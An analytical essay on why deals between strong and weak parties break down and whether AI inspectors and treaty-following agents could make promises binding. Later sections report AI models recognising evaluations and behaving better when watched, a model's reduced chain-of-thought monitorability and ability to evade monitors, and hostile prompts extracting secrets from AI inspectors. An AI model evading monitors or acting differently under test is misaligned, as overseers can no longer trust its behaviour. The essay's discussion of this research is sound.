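# AI verification and binding commitments in deals between strong and weak parties

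## Why agreements between unequal parties break down

When one party to an agreement is much stronger than the other, its promises are hard to believe. The stronger party may mean them today, but next year it will still be stronger, perhaps by more, and nobody will be able to hold it to them. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot prove that it won't. The problem arises between states, between governments and rebels, and between rulers and the people they tax. Some writers expect very capable AI to remove it by checking whether each party keeps the terms and making them impossible to evade. If AI could check and enforce any promise perfectly, would the strong treat the weak better?

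The stronger party to a deal is the one that would do better if the two sides reached no agreement. What each side expects in that case is its no-deal payoff. An inclusive deal gives weaker parties a secure share of what there is to divide, when the stronger party could have tried to take everything. Most of the difficulty is in making that share secure. A stronger party can give up a generous share this year at little risk to itself, but the weaker party will reasonably ask what happens the year after.

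### The puzzle of costly fighting

The standard treatment of why bargains fail comes from the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war wastes resources, so whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand without fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides did not find a settlement that both preferred to fighting. It is not enough to show that one side expected to gain from the war.

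In his illustration, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and any split between $31–$69 and $69–$31 is better for both. The surplus is what remains to divide after each side has received the least it would accept. Here it is $40, which equals the combined cost of the fight. More generally, suppose side A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c_A and c_B (as fractions of the prize). A accepts any share above p − c_A, and B accepts any division that gives A less than p + c_B. The range of settlements acceptable to both is therefore c_A + c_B wide, again the combined cost of fighting.

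Fearon's result that some peaceful bargain exists also holds when the parties are unequal, but it does not guarantee the weaker party a share. If fighting costs each party $20 and one has a 90% chance of winning the $100, fighting is worth $70 to the stronger party and minus $10 to the weaker one. A peaceful settlement can therefore give the stronger party anywhere from $70 to the full $100, because the weaker party would rather surrender everything than pay $20 for a 10% chance of winning.

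The result rests on three assumptions: there is one true probability of victory, the parties do not seek risk, and they can divide the prize finely. Critics usually challenge the last assumption, since some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon thought such cases were rarer than they look. Princes used to buy and sell land, the United States paid for Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among themselves. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility explains nothing by itself. The two sides can always raffle an indivisible prize at the odds that war would give them, and both then avoid the losses of war. The obstacle is that the loser of the raffle still has an army and may have no reason to accept the result. That leaves hidden information and the inability to commit as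 the two remaining explanations.

### Hidden information

If each of the two people in the $100 example is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split will satisfy both. But two rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so their disagreement must come from something only one of them knows, such as the state of its army, its plans, or how much it is willing to suffer. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing this information, but, as Fearon stressed, each side gains by exaggerating. A party that would settle for $30 has an incentive to claim that it needs $60, and its opponent knows this and discounts the claim.

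In a simple game, one side makes a single demand and the other, which alone knows how much a war would harm it, accepts or fights. Letting the informed side speak first changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, at least when the side making the demand does not choose it at random. Revealing the truth can also weaken the side that reveals it. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders could not persuade the Russians of their army's quality by announcing it, and explaining how they planned to win would have made them less likely to win.

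A small state or group may fight a war it expects to lose to show others how hard it is to subjugate. Fearon's examples are Finland against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia.

Better inspection would help with some of these problems. Verification, in the strict sense, means finding out whether a party is keeping the terms, and doesn't include responding to a breach. Similar tools might also let two rivals establish, before any deal, who would win a fight. Powell gives reasons to expect that this would prevent less conflict than one might hope. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's capabilities and resolve, so ignorance of them is a poor explanation for a war that continues into its ninth year.

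His other case is Britain in the late 1930s. In the usual models of hidden information, a state that knew exactly what its adversary required would always prefer conceding to fighting. But as the British government learned more about what Hitler required, it became less willing to concede. Uncertainty was real throughout the decade, but by 1939 what Britain had learned was making war more likely.

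### Promises that the stronger party cannot make

The second explanation applies even when neither side has secrets. Fearon describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can make that promise believable. Repeated dealings, which often help traders keep agreements, don't help here because the one who gets shot can't retaliate.

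The gunslingers lack enforcement, meaning something that makes a breach impossible or leaves the party that commits it worse off. Occasionally a party can supply this for itself with a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises its own later option to break a promise or withdraw a threat. A simple example is a deposit that the party forfeits if it cheats.

Suppose two sides have 100 units a year to divide for ten years, or 1,000 in total, and neither minds waiting for its share. If they fight at the start, the weaker party has a 40% chance of winning everything, and each side loses 100 units in the fight. Fighting is then worth 300 to the weaker party (400 less 100) and 500 to the stronger (600 less 100). So far, as in the $100 problem, there is plenty of room for a settlement, because avoiding the fight leaves a surplus of 200 to share.

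Now suppose that the stronger party is growing, and that from year two the weaker party's chance of winning falls to 5%. With 900 units left in year two, the weaker party would gain 45 on average and lose 100 by fighting, so it would submit and get nothing. Both sides know this in year one. The stronger party can hand over that year's 100 and promise a share of the next nine years, but the weaker party couldn't enforce the promise. The weaker party therefore fights in year one, because it expects 300 from fighting and only 100 from a deal.

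Both parties lose when the agreement breaks down. An enforceable promise of any total between 300 and 500 would have left both at least as well off as fighting. The stronger party would gladly have made such a promise but had no way to make it binding.

The weaker side starts this war. As Fearon observes of declining states, it attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even though it doesn't expect to be attacked. Inspecting every barracks on both sides would not prevent the war, because neither side is hiding anything and both already know what the stronger party will do in year two.

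Fearon also noticed that the weaker party has a commitment problem. It cannot commit itself to fight in year two, when fighting will be a bad idea. If it could, it would have some bargaining power then, but in this example not enough to make waiting worthwhile. A war in year two is worth 755 to the stronger party (95% of 900, less 100), so the stronger party would give up at most 145 of the remaining 900 to avoid one. Including the first year's 100, the weaker party would get at most 245, which is less than the 300 it can expect by fighting at once. With these numbers, the stronger party has to be the one that binds itself.

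Powell turned this arithmetic into a general condition. Call what the rising side can secure by force M₁, what the declining side can secure M₂, and everything there is to divide B, and let δ be the weight that the parties put on the next period relative to this one. Peaceful bargaining is sure to break down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is the growth in what the rising side can take, and the right side is the surplus. In the example, δ is 1, the left side is 755 − 500 = 255, and the right side is 1,000 − 800 = 200. The left side is larger, so there is war. The condition applies whichever side is ahead today. Powell showed that it also covers wars over first-strike advantages and disputes over land that is itself a source of military strength, so three commitment problems that had seemed separate share one mechanism.

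The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the weaker party's chance of winning falls from 40% to 5% over four years instead of one, by way of 34%, 26% and 16%, the stronger party can keep the peace by handing over 94, 98, 96 and 12 units in the first four years and nothing afterwards. The total is 300, and the weaker party would never do better by fighting. It ends up just as weak as in the one-year case, but it receives the units while it can still punish the stronger party for withholding them, so the parties need no enforcer.

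Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, raises a good objection to this argument by asking why the rising side doesn't simply limit its own future power. States sometimes do this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. In the ten-year example, the stronger party would only need to hold back its growth enough for the weaker party to keep a one-in-three chance of winning from year two. A later war would then be worth 200 to the weaker party. The 100 from the first year would bring its total to 300, so it would have no reason to fight now. Fearon allowed for this possibility and pointed to the old European practice in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains.

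The objection holds where a party can visibly give up some of its power and cannot soon rebuild it. If it can rebuild that power, its promise to stay weak needs an enforcer as much as its promise to share did. Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. Both governments clearly wished to avoid the Winter War that followed, and Stalin's inability to make a binding promise may have been part of the cause.

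### Rulers and the people they rule

Two firms in the same country can sign a contract even if they distrust each other, because the state will enforce it. Agreements between countries have no such enforcer. The commitment problem also arises within a country when the state, or whoever controls it, is one of the parties.

The Coase theorem holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining is costless, people will bargain their way to the arrangement that produces the most, whoever held the rights at first. Applied to politics, it implies that a ruler who is wrecking his country's economy should agree to stop in exchange for part of the resulting gain. Powerful groups might still enrich themselves at others' expense, but they would do so without reducing total output. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2002) thinks the record shows otherwise. One of his cases is North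 Korea, whose leaders kept policies that they must have known were failing because the alternative threatened their own position.

A ruler and his citizens cannot reach a deal because nobody stands above the ruler to enforce it. While he keeps his power, he cannot bind himself not to use it. If he gives it up in return for a pension, the citizens cannot bind themselves to keep paying, since he can no longer force them to. Fearon's *Fighting rather than Bargaining* describes a related argument by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. The poor are sometimes strong only briefly, and because the rich cannot commit to redistribute afterward, the poor may revolt while they can.

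In Acemoglu's model, citizens decide each year how much to invest, and then the ruler sets the tax. Once the investment is in place, the ruler's best move that year is to take everything. The citizens foresee this and switch to less productive work that he cannot tax, which leaves both sides poorer than they need to be.

Adding an enforceable contract to the model lets the ruler commit to a tax in advance. The citizens then return to the productive sector, and output reaches its maximum however power is distributed. But if the ruler holds all the bargaining power, he sets a tax that leaves the citizens no better off than if they had hidden from him, and he keeps the entire surplus. The citizens share in the gain only to the extent that they have bargaining power of their own, which the contract does not give them.

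Repeated dealings can restrain a ruler, as well as contracts. Citizens can threaten to move into untaxed work for good if the ruler ever seizes everything, and a ruler who values future revenue may then hold back. In Acemoglu's model, this threat secures full investment when 1 − β ≤ α(1 − b), where β is the weight the ruler puts on next year and α(1 − b) is the yearly gain from having the citizens in the productive sector. The condition is easier to meet when the ruler is more patient or the gain is larger. A ruler who expects to be overthrown has little reason to be patient and so seizes everything.

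Helping the weak by improving their alternatives can destroy cooperation altogether when there is no enforceable contract. A better fallback for the citizens raises b, which shrinks the gain from which the ruler gets his reward for restraint. Under an enforceable contract, the better fallback would instead raise what the citizens receive.

This kind of restraint also depends on the weaker party still having something to withhold. Acemoglu's citizens can always withhold their work, which the ruler needs. The weaker party in the ten-year example has nothing to withhold after year one, so concern for reputation will not get it paid.

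Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested a two-period version of the model with 160 students in Argentina, who played either rulers or citizens. In one group, no promise was binding. In two others, the ruler's promise had a 25% or a 75% chance of binding. In the fourth, only the citizen could make binding promises, so the ruler had to give up power to profit from them.

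More commitment led to better joint outcomes on average, even in the group where the ruler had to step aside first, but only large improvements in commitment made a significant difference. Galiani and colleagues report a similar pattern from an earlier experiment by Bracht and Feltovich, in which one player could put money into escrow as a pledge of good behaviour and only a high deposit changed what people did. In the ruler experiment, players also cooperated more than the theory predicts when promises were worth little, and less than it predicts when promises were worth a lot.

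The participants were students in a computer room, and it would be rash to infer from them how a government would behave. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that every small gain in reliability produces a little more cooperation. An enforcer that works a quarter of the time may be hardly more useful than none. The students also had an advantage that rulers and their subjects lack, because the experimenters enforced the binding promises and no player had the power to overrule them.

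## Verifying that the other side complies

In the Argentine experiment, a computer recorded every move, so everyone knew whether a ruler had kept a promise. Governments and rebel armies have no such record of each other's actions. They have to find out what the other side is doing before they can reward or punish it, and the other side often has good reasons to hide its actions.

### Past actions, present capabilities and future behaviour

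An inspector might check whether a state delivered the grain it owed last year, or count the missiles it has today and estimate how fast its factories could build more. In both cases the evidence exists in a ledger or a warehouse, and the difficulty is getting to it. Predicting how a government will behave in five years is a different problem, because the government may not have decided yet and another may be in office by then.

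Promises that must outlast a shift in power depend mostly on future behaviour. In the ten-year example, the stronger party's advantage jumps in year two, and the weaker party needs to know whether the stronger one will still hand over a share once it can safely refuse. Good conduct in year one is little help, because while the weaker party can still fight, the stronger one will hand over the share whether or not it plans to keep its word later.

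AI might change this because people can copy an AI agent, take it apart and test it in a simulated situation before the real one happens, which they can't do with a cabinet. If AI agents come to do much of the work of governments, inspecting them could provide evidence about later conduct that inspecting a barracks can't. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* defines commitment ability, roughly, as the extent to which an agent can give others a picture of its future behaviour that matches the agent's own picture.

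### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a party gains G if it breaks the terms unnoticed and loses L if the other side catches it, both compared with keeping the terms. If the chance of detection is d, a breach is worth (1 − d)G − dL on average. The party has no reason to cheat when this is zero or less, which means

d ≥ G/(G + L).

If a party would gain 900 units from an undetected breach and lose 100 if caught, deterring it requires at least a 90% chance of detection. Heavier penalties can make up for weaker inspection. Raising the penalty to 900 lowers the required chance to 50%, and raising it to 8,100 lowers it to 10%.

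Frequent inspections can also make up for weak ones, which is one reason to expect cheap AI inspectors to help. With a penalty of 100, a single visit that catches a cheat only 30% of the time is far from enough to deter cheating, but seven such visits have a 92% chance of catching it at least once. This assumes the visits are independent. If the same software makes all seven and has the same blind spot each time, the later visits add very little to the first.

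The timing of detection matters at least as much as its probability. L is the loss the other side can still impose when it finds out. If it finds out only after the cheater has become too strong to punish, L is zero and, by the formula, detection would have to be certain. Even certain detection would not deter cheating, because the cheater keeps its 900 whether or not anybody notices. The weaker party in the ten-year example faces this situation from year two.

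There is an important exception. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other offers it concessions for as long as it doesn't. Without any inspectors on the ground, such a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance the other side notices work that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus, the most the other side can offer as a reward. W is what conflict would be worth to the arming state once it had the new weapons, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, k is the cost of the work, and δ is the weight on the next period. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. A weapon that is quick to build or would change the balance of power therefore needs closer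 watching. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to police than a total ban, because one extra bomb matters much less to a state that already has a hundred.

Inspectors can raise τ as far as certainty. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection has no side effects, some level of it will always support a deal, even when a cheat could arm quickly and the other side would respond slowly. If detection is immediate, the second state knows as soon as the first starts to arm, and responds no more slowly than it would have without a deal. The deal has therefore left the second state no worse off, while the first has lost its reward.

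So a slow response does not have to ruin a deal if detection is fast and the other side still has a reward to withdraw. The result applies only to shifts in power that a state can choose to start or stop, such as a weapons programme. It does not help when the stronger party will grow stronger regardless of what it promises, as in the ten-year example.

### Inspections that expose targets

Arms control is rare, though it should be common if good enough inspection can nearly always support a deal. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries. Coe and Vaynman argue that deals are rare because inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also finds out how the base is laid out, how many soldiers guard it and what else it contains. A deal has to reveal enough to show that one side is complying, but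 not so much that the other side would do better to use the information in an attack. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Their clearest case is Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work. Meanwhile the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence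 that Iraq had weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict, the United States could have satisfied itself that Iraq was complying, and the 2003 war would not have happened. That attributes a lot to one cause, given how long Washington had been trying to remove Saddam. Their narrower claim, that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it feared exposure, has better support, since almost all the visits it obstructed were to sites of this kind.

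The same worry limited what the great powers could agree on between the world wars. They capped the number and size of large warships, which take years to build in open shipyards where spies can easily count them. They reached no agreement on aircraft or soldiers. Factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, conscription could expand an army quickly, and only inspectors inside the country could have tracked these changes. Britain refused to admit inspectors. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to protect France from Germany, and inspectors would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to do so.

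Better technology has sometimes made a deal possible. The superpowers failed to agree to freeze their nuclear forces in 1964, but agreed on similar limits in the SALT I talks after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. Mobile missiles were harder to count because they could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any site at any time, but its own officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a narrower arrangement. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

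The Soviet side of that story also shows the risk of taking security objections at face value. Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Governments and armies have several reasons to keep outsiders away, and it's hard to tell from an official memo which one applies.

### An inspector that reports only a verdict

The missile sensor worked because it revealed the answer to one question and nothing else. A sensor like that has to be designed for each object. A capable AI model could in principle do the same for questions that nobody can reduce to a measurement, such as whether a laboratory's records are consistent with civilian research.

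*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI model might check compliance without showing either party the other's private data. The parties first agree on a model, the exact instruction it will receive, what data may go in and what answers may come out. Each then supplies its private data. The model keeps no memory between cases, and the surrounding system blocks every output except the permitted ones. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. The model reads the company's code and database, and the system can release only YES or NO.

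For decades, cryptographers have had ways to answer simple questions about private information without revealing the information itself. For example, two millionaires can learn which of them is richer without disclosing how much either has. These methods are far too slow for long, messy documents. Running a modest-sized language model with one of them takes about five minutes for each word or fragment of a word. An AI inspector is much faster but does not provide mathematical proof. Shumailov and colleagues describe its guarantees as heuristic and say that current technology can only partly supply the properties it needs.

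Since then, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) has described a working prototype. The models run in a sealed environment on the chip, and the machine's owner cannot read or alter that environment. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program it is running, together with a random number that the other party has just chosen, so each party can check that the agreed program is running now. Duddu and He also trained the models to resist attempts to extract secrets and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if it reveals too much.

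In a test where outsiders asked models about a confidential document, hostile prompts got unprotected models to disclose protected details 59% to 100% of the time. With both defences running, hostile prompts succeeded 1% to 3% of the time, and roundabout questions succeeded up to 5% of the time. Checking an answer with no protected details took roughly ten seconds. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers told the system in advance which details to protect.

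A leak in every fifty answers might be tolerable for a bank, but not when the secret is a submarine's position. Restricting the output to YES or NO is safer, but the parties also have to limit the number of questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one location among a million, so an inspector that will answer anything can still produce a list of targets. It therefore matters that the parties fix the instruction beforehand.

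A sealed AI inspector also depends on the data it receives. If the inspected state controls the cameras, it can point them at an empty warehouse. People still have to install the sensors, protect them from tampering and make sure that there is no second warehouse. These physical tasks are what exposed Iraq's palaces. The AI inspector therefore eases the conflict between transparency and security when both sides know which sites and records matter, but it helps much less when the sites still have to be found.

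Errors are another problem, since an inspector that accuses honest parties gives them less reason to stay honest. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a map-colouring puzzle, it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. Models have improved greatly since then, but parties planning to rely on a model's verdict would want to measure its error rate on their own question first.

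### Inspecting the agents that carry out policy

The evidence discussed so far concerns past and present behaviour. For evidence about future behaviour, the parties would have to examine whatever will make the decisions. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that if states used AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that breached a treaty, they could inspect everything else less intrusively. Inspectors would examine the agents and could skip most of the bases.

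The same article gives a reason why states may need such inspection even if they don't want it. Officials who receive an illegal order sometimes refuse it or tell a journalist. An AI agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to the law has little reason to do either, and the article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. A government run largely by such agents would have fewer people who might defect, and defectors have mattered a great deal to verification in the past. According to Coe and Vaynman, the outside world discovered most of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled the country following a family quarrel.

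People can already copy an AI model and read all of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, but nobody can look through billions of them and say what the model will do in a new situation. This makes it harder to check whether a promise is sincere than early writers on the subject often assumed. They imagined AI systems reading each other's source code and seeing the answer at once. Leskelä points out that modern systems come out of training on huge amounts of data and may be as hard to read as brains. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but still cannot explain most of its behaviour, so being far more complex than a system does not seem to be enough to understand it.

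A more practical approach is to test the agent. Inspectors could stage a situation in which its side would gain by breaking the treaty and watch what it does. But the agent may realise it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognise evaluations and behave better when they do. This is a particular problem for a promise that has to survive a shift in power, because inspectors need to know what the agent will do once its side has become too strong to punish. Before the shift happens, they can only simulate it, and a capable agent will have many ways to check whether it is real.

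Inspectors might also read the agent's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second system can search these steps for signs of bad intent. This has been one of the more useful ways to see what models are doing, but it has recently become less informative. The model card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability, which is the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

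In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI says that systems of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions, and that it has found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text.

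These qualifications are reassuring to a company that worries about accidents, but they should not reassure a treaty partner, because a government that intends to cheat will tell its agents to evade the monitors. The adversarial test is therefore the relevant one. The trend may also continue. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of a network repeatedly, so more of the work can happen before the model produces any text. They feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning legible. Rival states that wanted to inspect each other's agents would need a similar standard before they built them.

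Two parties could avoid some of these problems by training the next generation of agents together. They would choose the training data and watch each stage jointly, so neither would have to inspect a finished system built by the other. Leskelä argues similarly that if several agents of similar ability build an arbitrator together and watch one another, each can be fairly confident that nobody has secretly biased it.

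With joint training, both sides would know where the agent came from but not how it will behave in situations that never arose in training, so they would still depend on tests and monitors. The argument also depends on the builders having similar ability. If one party understands the technology much better, it may be able to plant something that the other would not recognise even while watching.

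### Whether the weak can inspect the strong

The most intrusive inspections in Coe and Vaynman's cases were in countries that had just lost a war: Germany after 1918 and Iraq after 1991. Britain and France both thought the supervision of Germany had worked. Britain still refused to accept similar supervision at home, and Germany could not make it do so.

AI could widen this gap. Leskelä expects an agent to find it easier to hide its intentions from a less capable one. A party with better models and more computing power can search the other side's code more thoroughly and design tests that are harder to recognise. Even the sealed inspector depends on the chip's manufacturer, which Duddu and He assume every party trusts. Their examples are Intel and Nvidia, both American companies. They also exclude attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. A small state negotiating with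 the United States might reasonably hesitate to accept either assumption.

Under the detection formula, the party that is worse at detecting breaches must threaten a larger penalty to deter them. Suppose a breach would gain either side 900. If the stronger party can detect cheating 95% of the time, it needs to threaten a penalty of only about 47, while a weaker party that can detect cheating only half the time needs to threaten 900, about nineteen times as much. The weaker party is also less able to carry out its threat.

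The two sides also need to know different things. A stronger party usually worries that the weaker one is hiding weapons, a question about present capabilities that satellites and sensors can reasonably be used to answer. The weaker party worries more about how the stronger one will behave once its lead has grown. *Treaty-Following AI* describes this fear among states that lag in AI, which worry that a leading state might promise them a share of the benefits and then back out as the gap widens. Verification tools are much better suited to the stronger party's problem than to the weaker party's.

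Openness matters as well as strength, because open societies are easier to watch than closed ones, whatever their size. During the Cold War the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union, which is partly why it pushed for inspections and Moscow resisted them. A small dictatorship may learn more about a large democracy from newspapers and parliamentary hearings than the democracy can learn about it. How long this advantage lasts may depend on whether the officials who now talk to newspapers keep their jobs.

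A trusted third party could make up part of the difference. It could have more expertise than the weaker party, and it could enter sensitive sites on both sides and report only whether each was complying. Coe and Vaynman think that in principle this would remove the conflict between transparency and security. In practice, both sides have to believe that the monitor is impartial and that the other side cannot infiltrate it. In Iraq, the CIA reportedly infiltrated the inspection teams of UNSCOM, a United Nations commission, and so turned a nominally neutral inspector into a source of intelligence for the stronger side.

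Leskelä suggests that trust might also pass along a chain. If A trusts B because the two share many components, and B trusts C because of their shared history, then B can vouch for A and C to each other. Alternatively, the parties could build an arbitrator that certifies whether a promise is sincere and leaves punishment to others. This may be easier to accept than a joint enforcer with force of its own. The arbitrator would have to stay well ahead of every system it examined, and the parties would have to keep using part of what they gained from their agreements to maintain that lead. If one party is far ahead of everyone else, the others may not be able to build such an arbitrator without that party's help, in which case they would still have to trust that party.

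Several weaker parties could pool their money and expertise, buy chips from more than one supplier, and run an inspector that the stronger party does not control. This would make them more likely to detect a breach, but it would not give them a way to punish one. The inspector would help them most if it reported its findings to other states whose trade or cooperation the stronger party needs, because those states might be able to impose a penalty that the weaker parties could not.

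## Ways an AI system could make a promise binding

An inspector can discover that the stronger party has stopped keeping its side of a deal, but something else has to enforce the deal. AI might do that too. The proposals are of five kinds: a penalty that takes effect automatically, AI agents that refuse to break a treaty, an arbitrator that certifies intentions, a jointly built enforcer with its own weapons, and a merger of the rivals' AI systems into one.

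Leskelä surveyed most of these methods in 2020 and judged them on three criteria. First, a method should work for a wide range of promises, not only where circumstances help. Lending a camera to a sibling is fairly safe because the two will keep meeting, but strangers can't rely on that. Second, it should not require AI systems to have one particular design. Third, the agreements it makes possible should be worth more than the resources it uses. She found potentially serious drawbacks in every method. A weaker party also has to ask who could disable the mechanism that makes the promise binding once the balance of power has shifted.

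### Automatic penalties

The simplest device imposes a penalty automatically. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a control system that could order nuclear retaliation from sensor readings, with hardly any human involvement. A company that spends its money on a plant it can't resell shows its competitors that it intends to stay in the market. In both cases outsiders can believe the commitment because they can understand the mechanism, even if they don't trust whoever set it up. But they have to know the mechanism exists, and Leskelä points out that the Soviet Union told hardly anyone about its system.

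The forfeitable deposit is a peaceful version, and software can already hold one. A program running on many computers at once can pay out the money when certain conditions are met, and no single owner can stop it. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* reports that cryptographic devices are already in use and that studies have shown they can coordinate software agents, even against opponents with a lot of money at stake.

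The size of the deposit is a problem. In the ten-year example, suppose the stronger party hands over the first year's 100 units and promises another 250 over the following nine years. Breaking that promise in year two is unprofitable only if the stronger party would lose at least 250 by doing so. But there are only 100 units a year to divide, and the first 100 have gone to the weaker party, so the deposit must come from other wealth. If the stronger party had 250 spare units, it could hand them over at the start, and the parties wouldn't need a commitment device. A pledge is better than an upfront payment mainly when the asset is worth far more to its owner than to anyone else, as a country's power grid is.

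The parties also have to decide what happens to a forfeited deposit. If it goes to the weaker party, that party gains by faking a breach. Destroying the deposit removes that incentive, but then the weaker party gets nothing if the stronger one defaults anyway.

A weaker party could instead build its own automatic device to commit itself to fighting in year two. When war cost the stronger party the ordinary 100 units, this commitment was not worth enough to prevent a war in year one. If the automatic response raised the cost to 155, the stronger party would give up 200 of the remaining 900 units to avoid it. Added to the 100 from the first year, this would give the weaker party the 300 it could expect from fighting at once. This is the only one of the five devices that a weaker party could set up alone, but the party would need some means of doing serious damage, and the stronger party might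 attack before the device was ready.

Leskelä doubts that simple mechanisms can hold a clever party for long, because the party may have arranged its surroundings in advance so that it can still defect. A program can keep money out of the stronger party's reach, but it relies on a sensor or a person to report whether, say, a shipment of grain arrived, and the stronger party can tamper with the sensor or bribe the person. Mechanisms also misfire. For example, unusual weather has contributed to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons.

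Automatic penalties are cheap and don't depend on how anyone's AI works, but they can handle only simple terms. Leskelä thinks most interesting contracts could not be written into them. The parties could have an AI model interpret more complicated terms and trigger the penalty, but they would then have to trust the model, and automatic penalties were appealing because nobody had to trust anything complicated.

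### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Owners sometimes do better by hiring a manager who doesn't share their goal, which economists call strategic delegation. If a manager's only job is to keep the company in the market, whatever happens to profits, a competitor has little to gain from starting a price war to drive it out. This works only if the competitor already believes the owners won't change the manager's instructions when the price war starts, a point Leskelä takes from work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer.

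Treaty-following AI, which obeys its government except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty, is a delegate of this kind. *Treaty-Following AI* divides the arrangement into a legal part, the treaty text, and a technical part, the model and the tools and software that let it act. Programmers would train the agents to treat the text as a limit on what they may do, much as some AI companies already train models to follow a written set of principles, so they would not have to turn each clause into code. The agents could interpret the text under the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the parties could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes.

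The promise holds because a government needs someone to carry out a breach. If AI agents run its ministries, its customs service and much of its army, they will refuse an order to violate the treaty. The more work a government has handed to such agents, the harder it is to break the treaty without them.

The article suggests that this could make promises to share the benefits of AI "nearly irrevocable", even as the gap between the leading state and the others grows. But it is easier to arrange for agents to refuse forbidden orders than to deliver what is owed. A government can break a promise to share by doing nothing, and an agent that only refuses forbidden orders wouldn't stop it. The treaty would have to require some actions as well as forbid others, which the article allows for. For example, the agents that run the treasury could send the weaker party its share each year by default and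 refuse any order to stop.

Even then, the stronger government owns the agents. It could retrain them, replace them with agents that ignore the treaty, or give the job to people. The article lists outsiders hijacking an agent or swapping its configuration among the dangers, and an owner could do the same much more easily. The treaty could forbid replacement, and the agents guarding the data centres would then refuse to help with it. The government might have to send people to seize its own computers. That would probably be slow and conspicuous, so the weaker party would have some warning, though this would help only if somebody could still act on it.

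A government could also get around the agents by having a contractor do what they refuse to do, because the proposal covers only agents that states deploy, not private ones. By Leskelä's criteria, the device is fairly general and probably cheap, since governments would be paying for agents anyway. It depends heavily on how AI systems work, because developers would need a training method that makes an agent reliably follow a text in situations nobody foresaw.

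### An arbitrator that certifies intentions

A party that intends to keep a promise may only need a way to prove that intention. Leskelä doubts that even a very powerful arbitrator could read a party's intentions directly from the party's internal workings. The arbitrator would have to infer them from the party's origins and history, small inconsistencies in its behaviour, and other traces a deceiver had failed to hide.

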